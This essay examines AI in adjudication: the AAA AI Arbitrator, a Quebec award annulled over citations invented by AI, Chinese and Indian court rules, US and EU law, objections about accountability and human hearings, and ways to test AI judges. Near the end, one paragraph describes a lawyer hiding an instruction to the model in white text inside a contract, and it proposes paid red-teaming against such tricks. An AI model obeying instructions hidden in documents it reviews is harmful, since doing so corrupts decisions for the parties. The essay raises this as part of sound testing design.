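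Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports on a National Center for State Courts study of state judges who adopted generative AI early. The judges valued it most for administrative work, though some also used it to summarise filings or draft text.

A research aid can easily become an adviser. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told the Washington Post that he might begin an age discrimination case by uploading all the papers and asking the tool to identify statements that "appear discriminatory", according to Althouse's *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour* (2026). He called the tool "just an extra set of eyes". But such a case often depends on why the employer acted, so listing suspicious remarks is a first step towards finding a motive. The request also makes the model more likely to find such remarks.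 A judge could reduce that risk by asking, in a separate session, for evidence that age had nothing to do with the decision.

### An arbitrator that drafts but does not sign

The best-known product with a judge's title is in private arbitration, where the parties agree to let somebody outside the courts decide their dispute and to accept the result as binding. The "AI arbitrator" became available in November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It takes construction disputes between two parties, with no live witnesses, and only if both parties agree. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps:

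1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and check the system's summaries of them.
2. The system summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties comment.
3. It analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analysis.
4. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises, finalises and issues.

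Despite its name, the AAA AI Arbitrator only advises and drafts. A person signs the award and, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, is responsible for catching the system's mistakes. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and said in October 2025 that it was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. Because the system handles only cases based on documents, it excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is credible, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out.

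Before the ruling, the parties can correct the system's account of what they said, which few litigants can do with a human judge. But they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the draft rests on a bad argument that the human arbitrator finds convincing, the losing side learns of it only when the award is final. Parties don't see a law clerk's memo to a judge either, but a single AI system could work on every case of a given type in the country, far more than a clerk usually does.

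There is little evidence yet of how well this works. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it published the same figures before the launch, so they originally came from testing.

In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award after finding that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI, without the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* recounts the case. A care provider in Quebec had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The authorities he cited for upholding the deadline did not exist. The court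 found that he had delegated the decision because these invented sources were central to his reasoning and he had not checked them. It told the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but also said that an award need not be annulled just because AI helped to write it or because a citation is wrong.

Signing the award was therefore not enough. The court relied on an old principle, "he who decides must hear", which Sookman (2026) connects with each side's right to a hearing. The arbitration scholar Amy Schmitz doubts that US federal law would let courts enforce an award that no human had approved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

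### Courts in China and India

China has gone further than most countries in building AI into its courts, but it does not let AI decide cases. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court ruled out replacing judges with AI, however advanced the technology becomes, and said that judges may use its output only as a reference. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a language model that helps with filing, reading the case file, hearings and drafting.

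In *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?*, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024) describe how the Shenzhen court uses a model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This reverses the order in the American arbitration system, where a human revises what the machine proposes. The Chinese order protects the judge from being led by a draft, but it also removes a check. A judge who struggles to write convincing reasons may realise that the decision is wrong, whereas a model can write fluent reasons for either result. Liu and Li suspected that the model would strengthen judges' first impressions, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

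India has a strong incentive to automate because it has a backlog of more than 56 million cases, according to rawveg's *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026). Yet the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which an official committee published in June, would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". Under the draft, officials could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming a system's opacity or invented sources. The draft forbids using AI to reach judgments, set sentences or assess witnesses' credibility, but permits it for tasks such as scheduling, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

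The draft also has a gap. It requires reasonable care to verify AI output but lets the responsible officer skip the check after recording a reason. In a court with thousands of waiting cases, "lack of time" could become a standard reason. The rules are not yet in force. The committee took comments until July, and in late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft. Once final, they would take effect in each court only when its chief justice, or the chief justice of the High Court above it, sets a date.

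### What American and European law allows

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. The litigant argued that such a ruling was no longer a "judicial act", so the judge had lost the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Judge Gloria Navarro rejected that argument because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, Reason reports. Under her reasoning, a judge would not owe the loser damages even if she had left the whole decision to AI. The court did not decide whether the allegation was true, and it did not approve of the practice. A litigant can still appeal such a ruling or file a disciplinary complaint.

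In February 2026, judges on the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, warned that federal judges must not let AI replace their legal judgment or let the public think that it does, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. They were deciding an election law case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in some of his work. The warning did not decide the appeal, and the judges weren't sure that he had used AI in that case.

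Binding national rules on American judges' use of AI seem a long way off. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Formal rulemaking on AI has stalled over the burden on litigators and disagreement about how to define AI, and officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The best-known proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would not regulate judges' use of AI, since it concerns machine-generated evidence that parties offer in court.

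The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. The same goes for similar systems used in arbitration if the result has legal effects for the parties. Systems for office tasks, such as scheduling hearings or removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must document how these systems work, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

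The EU AI Act's preamble says that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, and AI judges are not on the Act's list of banned practices. A member state that wanted to use them would face greater obstacles in its own constitution and in the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal.

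### Whether a persuasive opinion is enough

The law professor Eugene Volokh made the best-known case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a contest in which a program and several human professionals write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program does at least as well as the average human, Volokh thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. We can't observe how a human judge thinks either, so we already rely on whether the written reasons persuade us.

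A persuasive text can be wrong. In Suttle and Lillis's contests, the stronger advocate won more often whichever side it argued, and Volokh's panel might reward the same skill if it favored the most persuasive opinions. Volokh can answer that human judges are also skilled writers. But a model's fluency isn't evidence that it relied on real cases, so the panel would need to check the sources as well as read the opinions.

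Disputed facts are a bigger problem. An expert can test a legal argument by looking up the cases, but an opinion about intent presents only the evidence its author selected. Suppose an opinion concludes that a benefits claimant lied, on the ground that she ignored a letter telling her that casual wages count. The reasoning looks sound unless the reader knows that the agency sent the letter to her old address. The panel would need the whole file to notice the omission, and it would then be deciding the case again. Volokh's test is therefore most convincing for appeals on agreed facts, where the quality of the legal reasoning is most of what matters.

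### Who answers for a verdict

A second objection would apply even if an AI judge never made a mistake. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a driver of manslaughter also drives, and could one day be the defendant. This gives the juror a reason to take care and the standing to blame the driver. A machine has neither, because it will never be a defendant.

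Actual courts fall short of this ideal. A wealthy judge is unlikely ever to be charged with benefit fraud. American jurors generally give no reasons for their verdicts, and *Phillips* confirms that a judge pays no damages even for a ruling made without thought. Human judges have little answerability if it means facing the consequences of their mistakes.

Human judges do have a weaker form of accountability. Somebody can ask them to explain a ruling, a disciplinary body can remove them, and they may feel ashamed of a bad decision. A government that used an AI judge could provide some of this by naming an official who must explain its errors and compensating the people it harmed. But Michigan's claimants waited years for compensation, and the courts ruled for the two officials they had sued. An official who did not make a decision may also be unable to explain it.

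How much it matters whether a judge understands the ruling depends on whether the ruling condemns someone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other penalties because it condemns the person punished. An order to pay a builder for extra work condemns nobody, but a murder conviction condemns the defendant, on behalf of the community, for doing a terrible thing and meaning to do it. If blame has to come from somebody who understands what they are blaming him for, an AI's guilty verdict could be correct and still not condemn him.

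### The right to a human hearing

Someone facing prison may want another person to listen to them and consider mercy, as well as a correct result. The Quebec court's principle supports this, because a party has no real hearing unless the person who listened also decides.

Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds that none of the usual grounds, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for reasons, supports such a right in every case. Human officials can also be biased, ignore what people tell them and give poor reasons. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system designed and tested to keep its errors and biases within proper limits.

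Experiments on public opinion support part of Huq's view. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an understandable decision, and in some conditions it may have disappeared. The preference for a human judge seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough people expected the judge to be than on whether the judge could understand a litigant's perspective. If so, some of the preference might fade as AI systems improve. But the participants were imagining somebody else's case, and a defendant facing life in prison may feel differently.

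Huq's standard is also hard to meet when a case depends on intent. To show that a system is well calibrated, its developers must compare its findings with the truth, and the truth about what a defendant was thinking is seldom known. Until someone solves that problem, courts could do little to enforce a defendant's right to a well-calibrated decision about intent.

### Whether legal standards would stop developing

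Judges develop standards such as "reasonable care" by applying them to new situations. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict a shift towards codified justice. They worry that machines would favour whatever is easy to standardise and measure. People might then come to expect less individual judgment from courts, and human judges would play a smaller part in correcting the law.

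The English law of recklessness shows what could be lost if an AI judge always followed precedent. From 1981, a person could be guilty of reckless damage for creating an obvious risk without noticing it, even if the person was a child. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted them under the 1981 test, and their first appeal failed. The House of Lords then abandoned the test and quashed the convictions, holding that a person is reckless only if they are aware of the risk. A model that followed precedent in every run, as GPT-5 did in the car accident experiment, would have kept convicting such children.

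A human trial judge would also have had to follow precedent, and the change came from the highest court. The objection is therefore much weaker against AI in trial courts than in appeal courts, provided people can still appeal. It still has some force in trial courts, because the Lords could reconsider the rule when somebody brought them a case in which it produced an unfair result. If a machine decided most cases and few people appealed, higher courts would see fewer such cases. A sensible precaution would be to have human judges review a random sample of the machine's decisions, including some that nobody had appealed.

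Private arbitration awards are usually confidential and set no precedent, so replacing a human arbitrator with an AI system would do little to hinder the development of the law.

### What human courts cost

It is fairer to compare an AI judge with the options people actually have than with an ideal court, because many people never reach a court. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer to recover a withheld deposit may have to choose between a cheap ruling from an AI system and giving up the money.

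Human decisions also depend heavily on who makes them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap that wide. Many asylum cases depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, so this inconsistency affects the kind of judgment that defenders of human courts value most.

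A model could remove much of the variation between judges, but it could also be consistently wrong. A model that is too harsh would harm every applicant, at least until somebody noticed, whereas a judge who is too harsh harms only the applicants in his or her own cases. However, researchers can test a model on thousands of cases and correct it, which they can't do with a judge.

The time an AI judge could save is easy to exaggerate, because deciding is only one part of a case. Suppose a murder case takes twelve months, and eleven are spent on investigation, disclosure of evidence, and waiting for witnesses and a courtroom. A system that decided instantly would shorten the case by at most one month, or 8%. A contract dispute decided on documents might take three months, including one spent reading the file and writing the award, so the same system could save a third of the time. In either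 case, an AI research or drafting tool might provide much of the saving while a human still made the decision.

### A contract dispute and a murder trial

A dispute between two construction companies over a late payment suits an AI decision-maker better than almost any other case. Both companies can get legal advice before choosing the system, and they can limit what it may award. The evidence is in documents. The legal question is mostly how a reasonable person would have understood them, so the private thoughts of the people who signed may not matter. If the system makes a mistake, money can usually repair the harm. The objections about blame and a human hearing are weak here, and the parties have already agreed to keep the case out of the public courts.

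These advantages come from the particular circumstances, not from contract law itself. A consumer who clicks "accept" on a phone contract has not chosen an AI arbitrator in the way a construction company has. Some contract disputes depend on intent, for example when a buyer says the seller lied about a leaking roof. The system would have to decide whom to believe, so the reasons for limiting it to documents-only cases would apply.

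In a murder trial, the state forces the defendant to take part. A finding of purpose instead of recklessness can mean life in prison, and no payment can return the years lost to a wrongful conviction. American defendants also have a constitutional right to a jury for serious crimes, so an AI system could not take the jury's place without the defendant's consent, and it is doubtful whether even consent would be enough.

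People are poor at detecting lies, so the usual argument that only a human can tell whether a witness is lying deserves less weight than it gets. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 sets of results in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model that read only the transcript might lose little by missing a witness's nervous look. But a trial also lets lawyers ask further questions. If a defendant says he never saw the cyclist, a lawyer can ask why he sounded his horn. A model could perhaps ask such questions too, but not if it only reads a finished file.

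The objection about blame and the risk of an irreversible error remain, but both are much less serious when the machine's finding can only help the defendant. For example, a court could have a model search old convictions for cases where the evidence of intent looks weak and send them to human judges for review. Wrongly flagging a case would waste the judges' time but would not send anyone to prison.

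A fraud case against a benefits claimant falls between the two examples. The sum may be smaller than in the construction dispute, but a finding of fraud means deciding that she lied, and she didn't choose the forum. An AI system could reasonably calculate what she owes. Whether she lied is closer to the question in the murder trial, even though the hearing may take only twenty minutes.

### How to test an AI judge

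A fair test would use new cases that can't have been in the model's training data. The model would get the same full file as a human judge, including contradictions and irrelevant documents, rather than a published judgment in which the facts are already settled. Several judges would decide each case independently. If two judges agree in 80% of cases, a model that agrees with a typical judge in 78% is doing about as well as another judge would. Requiring the model to match one particular judge every time would demand more consistency than there is between judges.

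A model can agree with judges and still be wrong about intent, so researchers need cases in which they know the truth to measure whether it can identify intent. They could ask several hundred volunteers to fill in a confusing benefits form and pay some of them to lie on it, while others would make honest mistakes. An investigator who didn't know who had been paid to lie would question everyone, and judges and models would then use the same record to decide who had lied. Paid lying in an experiment is not the same as fraud, but this would test whether judges and models can infer what each person knew, which most existing experiments simply tell them.

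The test should also change one fact at a time. The verdict should change when the defendant's knowledge does, but not when the only change is to his race, the order of the parties or how well his lawyer writes. Researchers can check the written reasons in a similar way. If an opinion cites a warning letter as proof of knowledge, removing the letter should lower the model's confidence that the defendant knew. If it doesn't, the letter probably wasn't the real reason for the finding.

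Lawyers will also try to exploit a system that decides their cases. One might hide an instruction to the model in a contract by using white text on a white page, where a human reader wouldn't notice it. Testers should therefore pay skilled people to try to trick the system, and count how often they succeed.

Evaluations should count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, because a single accuracy score doesn't show which error the model tends to make. Showing that wrongful convictions are rare takes a large test. If a model convicts none of *n* innocent defendants, its true rate of wrongful conviction is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Convicting none of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 criminal cases in which the defendant is known to be innocent, and nobody has assembled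 that many.

Testing an AI system as an adviser requires a different comparison, because the result also depends on the human it advises. The American Arbitration Association could run such a trial with its own cases. In each dispute, one arbitrator would work with the AI system and a second would decide from the same documents without it. Only the first arbitrator's award would bind the parties. A parallel set of practice cases should include some AI drafts with a planted error, to test whether arbitrators catch it. If arbitrators working alone agree with each other 80% of the time, detecting a fall to 75% would take roughly 1,100 disputes in each group. The system had produced no awards by March 2026, so reaching that number will take a long time.
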